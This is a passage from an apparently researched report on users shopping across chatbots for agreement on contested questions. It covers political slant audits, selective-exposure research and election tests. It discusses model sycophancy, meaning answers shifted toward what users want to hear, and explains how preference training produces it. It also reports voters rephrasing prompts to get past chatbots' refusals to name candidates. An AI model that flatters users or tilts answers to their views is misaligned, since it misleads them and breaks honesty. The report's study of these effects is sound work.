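# Users shopping across competing chatbots for agreement on contested questions

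## What shopping for agreement is and what it requires

Shopping for agreement means asking different chatbots a contested question, or switching to another chatbot, to get an answer that matches one's own view. For example, a tenant who believes in rent control might ask ChatGPT whether it works and be told that rent caps help people who already have a lease but tend to discourage new building. The tenant might dislike this answer, ask Gemini and then Grok the same question, and keep whichever answer is most favorable to rent control, all within a few minutes and for free.

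Users can shop for agreement because several chatbot providers, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, now sell products that are close substitutes for most everyday purposes. Most of the direct evidence on the practice dates from 2025 and 2026, and much of it comes from the United States.

In this report, a contested question is a political or moral question on which informed people disagree, wholly or partly because their values differ. Rent control is an example. Economists can measure how a cap affects rents and construction, but those measurements can't settle how much a sitting tenant's security should count against the chances of someone still looking for a flat. A tenant who asks several chatbots whether rents should be capped mostly can't find out later which one was right, although they could if the question were purely factual.

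### Slant, sycophancy and selective exposure

Slant, sycophancy or selective exposure could explain the tenant's agreeable answer, and people who worry about chatbots and politics often confuse them. Slant is a model's lean to one political side when it has no information about the user. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user believes or wants to hear. Selective exposure is a person's tendency to choose information sources that are likely to confirm what they already believe.

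A toy formula keeps them apart. Put views on rent control on a scale from −1 (it fails) to +1 (it works), and write the position of a chatbot's answer as

$$a = s + k u,$$

where $u$ is the view the user has let slip (zero if none), $s$ is the slant and $k$ is the sycophancy. Say the tenant sits at $u = 0.8$. A chatbot with $s = 0.4$ and $k = 0$ gives everybody an answer at 0.4. Another, with $s = -0.1$ and $k = 0.7$, gives the tenant 0.46 and gives a landlord at $u = -0.8$ an answer at −0.66. The tenant sees two nearly identical replies and has no way of knowing that one of the chatbots would have told the landlord the opposite. Selective exposure appears nowhere in the formula. It is the tenant's decision about which of the answers to keep.

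Researchers can tell slant from sycophancy because they can ask the same question as both a tenant and a landlord. Audits of slant ask a question without giving any information about the user, while tests of sycophancy keep the question the same and vary the user. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker et al., 2025) reviews tests of sycophancy and identifies five methods. Researchers open the prompt with a persona ("I am a 38-year-old PhD candidate"), reply "Are you sure?" to a correct answer and count how often the model drops it, plant misleading words in the question, pair an image with a false caption, or have a second language model do the grading. The persona method is the most useful for contested questions, since "Are you sure?" needs a correct answer to start from.

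But Batzner and colleagues point out that it can confuse sycophancy with personalization, which means adapting answers to what a chatbot knows or infers about a particular user. If a landlord asks about rent control and the chatbot explains how landlords can apply for exemptions, it is personalizing its answer, which the landlord would probably welcome. It is being sycophantic if it judges the policy more harshly for the landlord than for a tenant. Many real answers do a little of both. Batzner and colleagues also note that none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive the supposedly sycophantic replies. They prefer a more neutral term, such as "response alignment", when perceptions haven't been measured.

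*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader term, "social sycophancy", for replies that affirm the user's actions or self-image, whether or not they endorse a stated claim. In the paper's example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and is told that the choice made sense. The reply contradicts the user's statement but still gives the user the answer they were hoping for. This may be the more common form on moral questions, where people often ask about their own conduct.

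### How training on human preferences produces sycophancy

After its first stage of training, a language model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. To improve it, providers have people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. They use many of these picks to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$. The difference between two scores predicts the probability that a person would choose one answer over the other: $P(A \text{ over } B) = 1/(1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)})$. Providers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, does not distinguish an answer that people picked for its accuracy from one they picked because it agreed with them.

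Training can therefore amplify even a slight preference for agreement. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good. The reward model learns a score gap of $\ln(55/45)$, about 0.2. Providers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If the penalty has weight $\beta$, the best trade-off between score and penalty multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by $e^{0.2/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds rise about sevenfold, so a model that used to agree half the time now agrees about 88% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real training is messier, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on them. People do prefer agreement, at least for personal advice. In two experiments with a total of 1,604 participants, Cheng and colleagues had people read or chat with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic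 model about a quarrel. In both, people rated the quality of the sycophantic replies about 9% higher. Batzner and colleagues trace the explanation to Ethan Perez and colleagues, who in 2022 described sycophancy as a bias that results from this kind of training.

### Ways to get an agreeing answer

Switching to another provider is only one of the things the tenant could have done, and probably not the easiest. The same chatbot will often give a friendlier answer to someone who

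- rephrases the question, for instance by asking for the best evidence that rent control protects tenants;
- argues back until the reply softens, which is what the "Are you sure?" tests imitate;
- sets custom instructions, a standing text that applies to every conversation, asking for answers from a tenant's point of view.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026) includes interviews with two voters who rephrased their requests when a chatbot was reluctant to answer. Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles County, sent Claude a photograph of her ballot and asked whom to vote for, but Claude refused to say. She then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic options, and Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent mayor. A libertarian in Atlanta overcame ChatGPT's reluctance by telling it to go by the candidates' voting records. Both mainly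 wanted to get an answer at all, rather than a more agreeable one, and found they could do so by supplying their own politics.

Some users know that a chatbot may tell them what they want to hear. Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), outlined his political beliefs to ChatGPT before asking it about a Senate race, and told the reporter that it was "just kind of a people pleaser". A user may not need to state a view, since ChatGPT can draw on its memory of earlier conversations.

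Of these routes, only switching requires several providers. A monopolist's customers could still rephrase, argue and write custom instructions. This difference matters for any proposed per-model fix, a change by one provider to one model, such as training it to be less sycophantic. Such a fix can make arguing back less rewarding, but it does not change other providers' chatbots.

Switching can mean a one-off comparison or a lasting preference. A tenant who asks three chatbots one evening and goes back to ChatGPT the next morning has only compared them. If the tenant instead concludes that Grok is "better on housing" and uses it from then on, they also get that provider's slant on every other subject. Only lasting preferences can add up to political sorting, in which people with different political views use different chatbots.

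Motive is harder to observe. A person who asks three chatbots the same question may be looking for agreement, or may want a second opinion, as a patient might from another doctor, which is usually sensible. Someone looking for agreement stops at the first answer they like, while someone who wants a second opinion might keep asking after that and gives some weight to the answers they dislike. Usage logs that record only visits to several chatbots aren't enough to tell the two apart, and people are likely to describe their own motives too favorably.

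### Four conditions

Shopping for agreement matters for beliefs or for companies only if chatbots give different answers, users notice the differences, users prefer the answer that agrees with them, and switching is easy.

Shopping for agreement is useful only if some chatbots agree with the user and others don't. If every chatbot leaned the same way on rent control, users on that side would have no need to shop, and users on the other side would find no chatbot that agreed with them. Anthropic has said that people who ask Claude about politics should get balanced responses that help them reach their own conclusions. If every chatbot responded this way, shoppers would find little agreement until one provider changed its approach. If every chatbot were sycophantic, shopping would be unnecessary because the first one would already have agreed.

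Users may not notice that a chatbot's answer is slanted. Someone who uses only one chatbot has nothing to compare it with, and the slant can be a matter of which facts come first. The tenant noticed because the disappointing answer was about a subject they already had opinions on.

There is some evidence that users prefer agreement. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. But each participant used only one version of the model, discussed a personal conflict, and was not offered a competing chatbot. People might respond differently on political questions. They also choose chatbots for reasons unrelated to opinions, such as price or coding ability, so a user annoyed by a chatbot's answer about rent control may keep using it because it writes good code.

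The switching cost is what a user loses in money, effort, habit or stored history by moving to another chatbot. For a one-off comparison it is close to zero, because the tenant only has to open another tab. A permanent move can mean giving up a paid subscription and months of accumulated conversations. The fourth condition is therefore easily met for comparison but much less easily for lasting preference, and we can infer little about one from evidence about the other.

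### How many people ask chatbots about politics

About half of US adults use chatbots, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey of 5,119 adults that the nonpartisan Pew Research Center ran in February 2026. ChatGPT reached 44% of adults and Gemini about a quarter, while Grok and Claude each reached one in ten or fewer. Those shares add up to well over half, so a fair number of people must use more than one chatbot. About 13% of adults got news from chatbots.

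Published figures on how many people ask chatbots for election information vary widely. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) puts it at 8% of adults, based on a Pew survey of 5,273 people in mid-October, three weeks before the midterms. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by Princeton researchers in the Algorithms+Elections Project, compares that 8% with a figure of 40% from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center, and attributes the gap to how the question is asked.

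Other polls make that explanation believable. Estimates depend heavily on what counts as use. In Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, 2% of adults surveyed in August 2025 said they got news from chatbots often, 7% sometimes and 16% rarely, which makes the total 9% or 25%, depending on whether "rarely" counts. The topic matters too. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April poll of 1,000 adults, roughly 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics. The other 44% or so did at least occasionally, which is close to the high figure for elections. Pew's 8%, by contrast, covers current use for one particular election.

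Asking people about their plans gives a figure in between. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May poll of 1,892 registered voters by the firm Change Research, in which 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates and 62% expected to use Google Search, which often places an AI-written summary above its results. Six in ten adults told Pew in February that they read such summaries, and totals could easily shift by several points depending on whether respondents count that as "using AI".

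The low figure is the better guide to how many people might shop for agreement about elections, since someone who asks a chatbot about politics once a year has little occasion to compare several. It undercounts the people who ask about contested questions in general, because some of those questions, like our tenant's, aren't about elections.

People also ask chatbots about politics more often for facts than for judgments, which limits how many could be shopping for agreement. In *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, a 2026 article on Pew's detailed results, the local news site FingerLakes1.com reports that 76% of these users wanted candidates' positions and 71% wanted to check something they had heard elsewhere. Only 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for (the margin of error for this small group is 5.7 points). *What We Now Know About AI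 and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes work by Jonathan Nagler of New York University on conversations with Grok and on WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users donated. Political questions made up between 5% and 18% of queries, and requests for facts far outnumbered requests for a judgment. Still, 40% of 8% is about 3% of US adults, or some eight million people who asked a chatbot for help in choosing a candidate.

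## How far the major chatbots differ on contested questions

Those eight million people had a reason to ask a second chatbot only if it would have answered differently, and political quizzes suggest that it often wouldn't have. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models three questionnaires like those people use online to find out where they stand politically. About 96% of the models landed in the libertarian-left quarter of the Political Compass, the best known of the three. The models they plotted included Llama 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

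Models in the same quarter can still differ, and the differences are stable. When Sakhawat and colleagues gave the quizzes to seven models in ten wordings, the choice of model explained more than 90% of the variation in scores and the wording less than 2%. The differences could still be small, because the choice of model would also explain nearly all the variation if the seven models' scores were very close together but didn't change with the wording.

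### Short answers to policy questions

A quiz makes a model pick from a list of answers, which isn't how most people ask about politics. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, put open questions to six models for the Washington Post. Researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth had written the questions to resemble what people might ask a chatbot. Stanford's Graduate School of Business reports that the researchers put 30 of these questions to 24 older models and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the replies.

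Schaul queried the models through their APIs, which let programmers send text to a model without using the provider's app. Before each question, he included a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, to answer in ninth-grade English and no more than 30 words. Schaul marked by hand whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. As a check, the Post asked every question five times, and the share of answers in each category stayed roughly the same.

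The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* compares six chatbots' answers to 30 questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93%. The share of answers with only left-leaning arguments was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya (a model from the right-wing social network Gab), 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Claude and Grok differ by only one answer on this measure.

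One of the questions was about Citizens United, the 2010 Supreme Court ruling that loosened limits on corporate spending in elections. GPT-5.5 answered that the ruling should be overturned, while Gemini and Claude set out both views. A user who disliked GPT-5.5's answer would have found one they liked better by switching to Gemini or Claude.

If the results are taken at face value, a progressive would mostly find agreement in GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek at the first attempt. A conservative would have more reason to try several chatbots but would be less likely to find agreement, since none of the six took only the right's side more often than only the left's. On most questions, the conservative's best option would be Gemini, which would at least include the right's arguments.

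Critics objected above all to the word limit, because 30 words leave little room for a second side. They also questioned what the Post counted as right-leaning. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. Most Republicans would probably say no, so a model that says no isn't showing left-wing bias. The Decoder adds that on some topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights. OpenAI and Google told the Post that they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers, and Anthropic said that Claude normally has more space to give context.

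One critic reran the test on two of the models, removing its constraints step by step. Other AI models graded the answers. In a check beforehand, one of these graders matched the Post's own labels in 178 of 180 cases.

| Answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80% | 43% |
| Rerun without the word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Rerun without any system prompt | 34% | 9% |
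| Same, only questions that divide the parties | 16% | 0% |

The last row leaves out any question where fewer than 30% of Democrats take the left-leaning side or fewer than 30% of Republicans take the right-leaning one.

On that last set of questions, GPT-5.5 still favored the left's arguments at least slightly in 73% of its answers, compared with about 30% for Claude. But roughly four in five of GPT-5.5's answers, and all of Claude's, gave the right's arguments real consideration. The rerun better reflects what ordinary users see, since few people ask for 30-word answers. The Post's figures are closer to what someone gets when they demand a quick verdict.

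### Asking for a candidate

Counting arguments doesn't show which side a model would take if it had to choose. Convovo, a research and design studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, tested this on two newer models. On October 21, 2026, it asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 congressional and governors' races, three times per race. The prompt gave no information about the race except its name. It asked for one candidate and told the model not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding". Both models could search the web.

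GPT picked Democrats 97% of the time and Grok picked Republicans 92% of the time, according to widely reported figures that exclude refusals and minor candidates. The full counts below are derived from figures in *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report based on Convovo's published data.

| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Other | 13 | 24 |
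| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

GPT recommended a Democrat in 75% of all its answers, and Grok recommended a Republican in 66% of its answers. Bot Mutiny's *Study* (2026), a summary of TechCrunch's reporting on the experiment, puts agreement between the two models at less than 10%. Both models often went against local majorities. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. Grok was more likely to recommend a Democrat when the Republican faced a scandal, such as claims of sexual harassment.

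Few users would see a gap this large, partly because Convovo used the developer interface. When it put the same question to the ChatGPT and Grok apps, both refused to answer. OpenAI made the same point in its reply to TechCrunch. But Parikh later got recommendations from both apps with simple prompts, and they largely matched the earlier picks. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), NPR got lists of candidates from four of the five chatbots it pressed. A user who wants a name can usually get one with some effort, as the voter in Los Angeles County did with Claude.

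Grok's preference also depended on the setup. Convovo ran the 479 races again with search turned off and the candidates' names and parties written into the question. Grok refused all three times in 441 races, while GPT did so in 43. In a smaller trial of 30 races without search, GPT chose 24 Democrats and one Republican. Grok refused 27 times, and its three picks were all Democrats. Parikh concludes that GPT's lean is built into the model, while Grok's comes from what it searches for and reads. This is plausible, but Convovo changed both the search setting and the question in the larger run, and either change could have triggered the refusals. Every request to Grok also carried about 1,240 tokens (word fragments) of extra input that the researchers hadn't written and couldn't read. In 2024, MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* had already noted that refusals differed between online and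 offline models.

The two models drew on different sources. In Convovo's test, Grok's searches brought up a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) asked five models a more neutral, open-ended question about each of the 35 Senate races, every day for the 18 days up to the election. In that test, Grok used the New York Times more than any other news outlet. Convovo's demand for a verdict may have led Grok to partisan voter guides, which offer verdicts, but the two tests also differed in other ways.

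Miyazaki and Thompson also found that most pairs of models shared fewer than 10% of their sources when given the same question on the same day. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for candidates' positions in only 6%. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites. A voter who switched models would have read about different aspects of the race, even if neither model had recommended a candidate.

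Chatbots disagree much less when the voter supplies the values. Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups* tracks the models behind the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In its published example, an undecided Alaskan who wanted to limit new oil and gas development asked which candidate for governor best fit that priority. All four models named the same Democrat. Over the 30 days to November 1, 2026, at least one of the four named a different candidate on 42% of identical questions.

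A voter who switched once, between two of the four chatbots at random, would have got a new name less often than that, somewhere between 21% and 42% of the time, because when one chatbot disagrees with the other three, only half of the possible pairs disagree. Some of those changes would be chance, since a model can answer the same question differently on two tries. Compared with the polls, the four chatbots together leaned Republican in some races, such as the Maine Senate race, and Democratic in others, such as Ohio's, though pooling them could hide opposite leans. Even so, GPT and Grok can't have disagreed on more than 42% of these questions, whereas in Convovo's test they disagreed in over 90% of races. Matching candidates to a stated priority mostly means looking up their records, so a model's slant affects the answer less.

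### Chatbots sold on their politics

Some companies market chatbots to one political side, but users shopping for agreement can't count on the answers to match the branding. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, tested seven chatbots with two political quizzes in autumn 2025, asking each question three times and repeating the instruction up to five times if a chatbot refused. Gab's Arya came out as a "faith and flag conservative", the position furthest to the right on the Pew quiz, and rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20. But it contradicted itself on 42.5% of the questions, and sometimes gave three different answers to the same one.

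Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's network Truth Social, cited mostly conservative outlets, often for material barely related to the question. Its answers still placed it on the left in both quizzes, so a conservative who judged it by its links would have been misled. Brookings attributes the left-leaning results to Perplexity, the general-purpose search tool that Truth Search runs on.

Arya was less conservative in the Post's June 2026 test, where it gave a left-leaning argument 12 times more often than a right-leaning one. Gab may have changed the model between the two tests. Alternatively, part of Arya's conservatism may come from instructions that Gab adds to its own app, which the Post's test may have bypassed, whereas Brookings used a paid subscription to the product. If so, Gab's customers get a more conservative chatbot than the Post's figures suggest.

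Grok's record is even harder to summarize. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in Fortune that a July 2025 change to its system prompt told it to assume that some media information is biased, and that it soon described electing more Democrats as "detrimental". Yet *AI's Political Architecture*, which covers models released by late summer of that year, reports that Americans rated Grok the most left-wing model. Brookings then found that Grok had moved right on the Political Compass but still counted as an "establishment liberal" on the Pew quiz. By June 2026, Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the Post's test, though it still gave more left-leaning ones. These tests differ too much to establish a trend, but they show that someone who moves to Grok for its conservative reputation can't count on a conservative answer to the next question.

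### Moral questions

Several of the Post's questions were as much moral as political. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. Grok 4.3's answer on transgender rights was exclusively right-leaning. The Decoder suspects deliberate intervention because the answer matches Elon Musk's public stance, but one question is weak evidence for that.

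The models came closest to agreeing on the question about conquering territory. Five of the six offered no argument in favor, while Gemini, the most balanced of the six, suggested that expansion could strengthen the US economy. A user looking for a defense of conquest would therefore have found one only from Gemini. Because Gemini always presents two sides, its answers are close to its competitors' on questions that split the public but differ from them where nearly everyone agrees.

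These questions are all about what governments should do. People also ask chatbots personal questions, such as whether they owe a brother an apology, and a model's political leaning is a poor predictor of its answer. On such questions, chatbots' tendency to affirm the user, which Cheng and colleagues studied, may matter more than the choice of provider.

### When a second chatbot gives a different answer

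ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini will probably give the same main arguments to someone who asks about a current political dispute at normal length in the ordinary app. They differ in which side they present more favorably, and a user has to read fairly closely to notice. Some chatbots also refuse questions that others answer. In Brookings' quizzes, Gemini refused throughout and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused often, although its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, had regularly answered.

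The chatbots' disagreement becomes obvious when a user insists on a short answer or a verdict. They differ most when simply asked whom to vote for, though ChatGPT and Grok usually name someone only through the developer interface or after some persuasion. Voters who state a priority first get more similar answers across chatbots, but they also give the chatbots something to agree with.

Chatbots may differ on questions of fact simply because some give worse answers. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), which tested six models on practical questions about voting, rated 89% of GPT-5.5's answers accurate, specific and complete, compared with 66% for Grok 4.3 and 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Differences in answer quality probably also explain some of the disagreement between chatbots about candidates' records, so a user who picks the answer they prefer may be picking a wrong one.

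All these results are for particular model versions. The Post tested GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 in June 2026, and four months later Convovo was testing GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7. If rent control is like the other policy questions, the tenant would mostly have seen the same points about sitting tenants and new building in all three apps, with different emphasis. Asking each app for a one-sentence yes or no would have produced more disagreement and removed most of the arguments the tenant didn't want to hear.

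## What research on selective exposure predicts

Differences between chatbots lead to shopping only if users prefer the answer that agrees with them. Psychologists have studied this preference since the 1950s, using speeches, newspaper articles and television channels. Economists later asked whether someone who only wants the truth might have the same preference.

### Dissonance theory and its critics

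In 1957 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, when their beliefs conflict with each other or with something they have done. To relieve this discomfort, a person who has committed to an opinion looks for information that supports it and avoids information that doesn't. The theory predicts that a tenant who has campaigned for rent control will dislike a ChatGPT answer that raises doubts about it and want to hear from a source that rejects those doubts.

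An early experiment fit the theory of selective exposure well. Mothers said whether they thought genes or environment mattered more to a child's development, then chose between two speeches, and the great majority chose the one on their own side. But many other experiments found no such preference. Sears and Freedman (1967), in *Selective Exposure to Information*, questioned whether people have any general tendency to prefer supportive information. Two years earlier, they had reviewed 14 research reports and found that laboratory experiments contradicted this tendency about as often as they confirmed it. Outside the laboratory, audiences mostly heard their own side. Sears and Freedman thought circumstances could explain this, as when a rich voter hears mainly Republican arguments because the neighbors are Republicans.

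Circumstances could produce political sorting among chatbot users too. If conservatives use Grok more than liberals do, it may just be because they spend more time on X, the social network that offers it.

### How strong the preference is

*Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) pooled 91 studies with just under 8,000 participants. In a typical study, people stated an opinion or made a decision, saw a short list of titles, half of them on each side, and picked what they wanted to read. On average they preferred the agreeing items by 0.36 standard deviations, which corresponds to odds of 1.92 to 1. In a choice between one item on each side, about 66% of people would pick the agreeing one. Dolores Albarracín told the University of Illinois News Bureau that people are willing to seek out the other side close to one time in three.

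Results vary a lot around the average. The shares in the table below come from converting d into odds with the formula that Hart and colleagues used, odds = $e^{1.81d}$.

| Situation | d | Share picking the agreeing item |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.36 | 66% |
| Political issues | 0.46 | 70% |
| Issue tied to people's values | 0.51 | 72% |
| Issue not tied to people's values | 0.24 | 61% |
| Low confidence in one's own view | 0.45 | 69% |
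| High confidence in one's own view | 0.23 | 60% |
| Only low-quality information on offer | 0.00 | 50% |
| Disagreeing information more useful for the task | −0.39 | 33% |

Hart and colleagues explain the pattern by two motives. People want to defend what they already think, and they want to be right. The first motive is stronger when an issue touches their values. Contested questions do so by definition, so the figures of 70% and 72% are the best guide to how people would choose between two chatbots' answers about rent control. The second motive can reverse the preference. People who expected to debate an issue, for instance, had a use for the other side's arguments and tended to pick them. A student who has to argue against rent control in a debate is probably not shopping for agreement. Only 11 of the 300 groups in the analysis expected a debate, so the size of the reversal is uncertain.

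Across all the studies, people who had just read something they disagreed with showed no stronger preference for supportive material (0.27) than people who had read nothing beforehand (0.38). This is some evidence against the idea that a disappointing answer sends people shopping. Dissonance theory predicts that people look harder for support after a challenge, and one German experiment did find this. The preference was weaker among people who had just read something supportive (0.16), perhaps because they already had enough support.

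These studies are also old and artificial. Their median publication year was 1981, and university students made up 84% of the groups. The measured preference may be too low because of the reliance on students, since the few groups that included other adults showed a stronger one (0.66).

### News labels and headlines

People choosing between chatbots usually can't see the answers in advance, so they have to choose by name. Iyengar and Hahn, in *Red Media, Blue Media* (2009), tested how much a name matters. In spring 2006 they showed 1,023 registered US voters four headlines at a time and asked which story they would like to read. For about three-quarters of the voters, each headline carried a randomly assigned logo from Fox News, CNN, NPR or the BBC. The rest saw the same headlines without logos, so any difference between the two groups must come from the logos.

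Republicans strongly preferred stories with the Fox logo and picked a given CNN or NPR story only about 10% of the time. Democrats avoided Fox just as strongly but divided their choices among the other outlets. The split was widest for politics, race relations and the Iraq war, but also appeared for crime, sport and travel. Among Republicans, the Fox logo nearly doubled the appeal of travel and sports stories. If chatbots acquire partisan reputations like those of news outlets, a user who avoids Grok for its politics might also avoid it for holiday planning.

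The voters in this experiment could choose only one story at a time, so picking a Fox story meant passing over the others. Garrett (2009) removed that constraint in *Echo chambers online?* to separate seeking agreement from avoiding disagreement, which Festinger had treated as one thing. He recruited 727 readers of two partisan websites, the left-wing AlterNet and the right-wing WorldNetDaily. Each reader saw descriptions of five current news stories on a topic of their choice, ticked as many as they wanted to read, and rated how far they expected each story to support or challenge their views. They then had 15 minutes to read.

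Expected support affected which stories readers chose much more than expected challenge did. On a scale from 2 to 10, each extra point of support raised the odds of choosing a story by about 28%. Each extra point of challenge lowered them by about 6%, which was only marginally significant. Once readers had opened a story, they spent about 9% longer on it for each extra point of challenge they found, possibly because they were looking for flaws. Three-fifths of these readers called themselves strong partisans, so Garrett thinks ordinary readers may not avoid challenges at all.

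Garrett's result suggests that a balanced chatbot answer needn't drive users away. A tenant who gets both sides of the rent control debate from Gemini finds some support for their view, and the opposing arguments deter them only mildly. A chatbot that gives only the other side's case offers no such support to offset those arguments. If people had to choose between a source almost wholly on their side and one almost wholly against it, Garrett expected them to choose the first.

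### What browsing records show

People's actual news habits are less partisan than their choices in experiments. Researchers measured these habits by paying volunteers to install software that logs the websites they visit. *Media Measurement Matters*, a review by Wittenberg, Baum and colleagues, reports that several recent studies found left-wing and right-wing Americans reading much the same mix of online news. People often visited sites on their own side, but they also regularly visited mainstream sites and some opposing ones. Studies in Germany, Spain and Israel found similar patterns. Tyler, Grimmer and Iyengar disputed this conclusion in 2022.

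Part of the gap between surveys and browsing logs comes from how researchers ask. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that people who name Fox News as their preferred source may be expressing a political identity more than describing a habit, and may visit its website only occasionally. The logs, meanwhile, miss television and radio, and researchers usually score the slant of a whole website, so a conservative who reads only the conservative columnists in a mainstream newspaper would appear to read a balanced mix of views.

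Both kinds of evidence can be right because they measure different things. In the experiments, people have to choose between two labeled options shown side by side, while at home most people open the site they always open. The 70% figure from the experiments therefore applies to users who have two chatbots' answers in view and have to pick one. It is little help in estimating how often users compare answers this way, and polls on whether people would like a chatbot that shares their politics are likely to overstate how many would use one.

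### Searches and prompts

Users of a search engine or chatbot, unlike newspaper readers, help determine what they read by how they phrase their questions. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies of the consequences, with 9,906 participants. In the first study, participants rated their beliefs about topics such as caffeine, nuclear energy and crime rates, then wrote a search term to learn more. Depending on the topic, 9% to 34% of the terms leaned one way, such as "caffeine health risks", and these tended to match the participant's existing beliefs. The correlations between beliefs and search terms were modest, from 0.13 to 0.24, but rose to 0.34 when participants chose a food or drink they were unsure about.

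Leung and Urminsky then randomly assigned people slanted search terms to test whether the wording mattered. People who googled "nuclear energy is good" ended up far more favorable to it than those who googled "nuclear energy is bad". A further study replaced the Google results with answers from ChatGPT 3.5. The two wordings left people's views about half a standard deviation apart on gas prices, crime and nuclear energy. (The paper prints a gap of 0.1 for caffeine, which looks like a misprint, since a gap that small could hardly have been significant with that many participants.) ChatGPT had mentioned the opposing view each time, usually near the end. Urminsky concluded in Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026) that a caveat at the end of an answer isn't enough.

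When Leung and Urminsky asked these people about their motives, only 5% to 11% said they had worded the search to confirm what they believed, and excluding those people barely changed the results. People tend to underreport such motives, but the answers are fairly believable here because most of us have little stake in whether coffee is healthy. Motives may differ on political topics, and Urminsky told Chicago Booth Review that he would expect quite different answers on hot-button issues.

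Agreement among several chatbots may be weaker evidence than it seems. If the tenant asks three chatbots why rent control protects tenants, all three will probably explain why, and the tenant may mistake their answers for three independent opinions. In one of Leung and Urminsky's studies, half of the 130 participants ran a second search before giving their final view. Their final beliefs matched their original ones at least as closely as did the final beliefs of participants who searched once. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit from searching again, but people evidently didn't use the second search to look at the other side.

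Changing the tool worked better than changing the user. Leung and Urminsky built two versions of a chatbot and asked 793 people to use one of them to learn how age affects mental ability. One version answered the question as directly as it could, and the other was instructed to cover several perspectives. People who used the broader version came away with noticeably more positive views of aging minds, and they rated its answers just as useful and relevant. On a topic like this, a provider could offer broader answers without disappointing its users.

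The preprint *In Search of Vivid Deliberation or Reinforcing Echo?* directly addresses political conversations in three online studies. The first examined the prompts that about 1,000 people wrote to ChatGPT on political topics. The prompts showed only limited signs of seeking agreement and none of avoiding disagreement, which is consistent with Garrett's findings on readers. In the second, 970 people received an answer that agreed with them, disagreed with them or gave both sides. They found the disagreeing answers the least credible and, after reading one, were more inclined to seek agreeing information. In the third, 495 people saw previews of ChatGPT's arguments and selected more from their own side than from the other.

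The second study is the most relevant to shopping for agreement because it tests what users do just after reading an unwelcome answer. Its results support Festinger's prediction, while those of the older experiments, taken together, didn't. This may be because a chatbot's answer feels like a personal reply, while a pamphlet in a laboratory isn't addressed to anyone in particular. But the participants could seek agreement only within ChatGPT, so experiments that offer a choice of chatbots are needed to test whether users would go to a competitor.

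### Why a truth-seeker may prefer an agreeing source

Participants in the second ChatGPT study may have had a good reason to find the disagreeing answers less credible. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro set out the reasoning in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), which models how readers judge newspapers whose quality they can't observe.

Suppose a user is 80% sure that A is true and B is false. A could be a claim about facts, such as that rent caps reduce new building. The user consults a chatbot that may be good, in which case it is right 90% of the time, or poor, in which case it is right 60% of the time. Beforehand, the user thinks the two are equally likely. The chances that each kind of chatbot will agree with the user are

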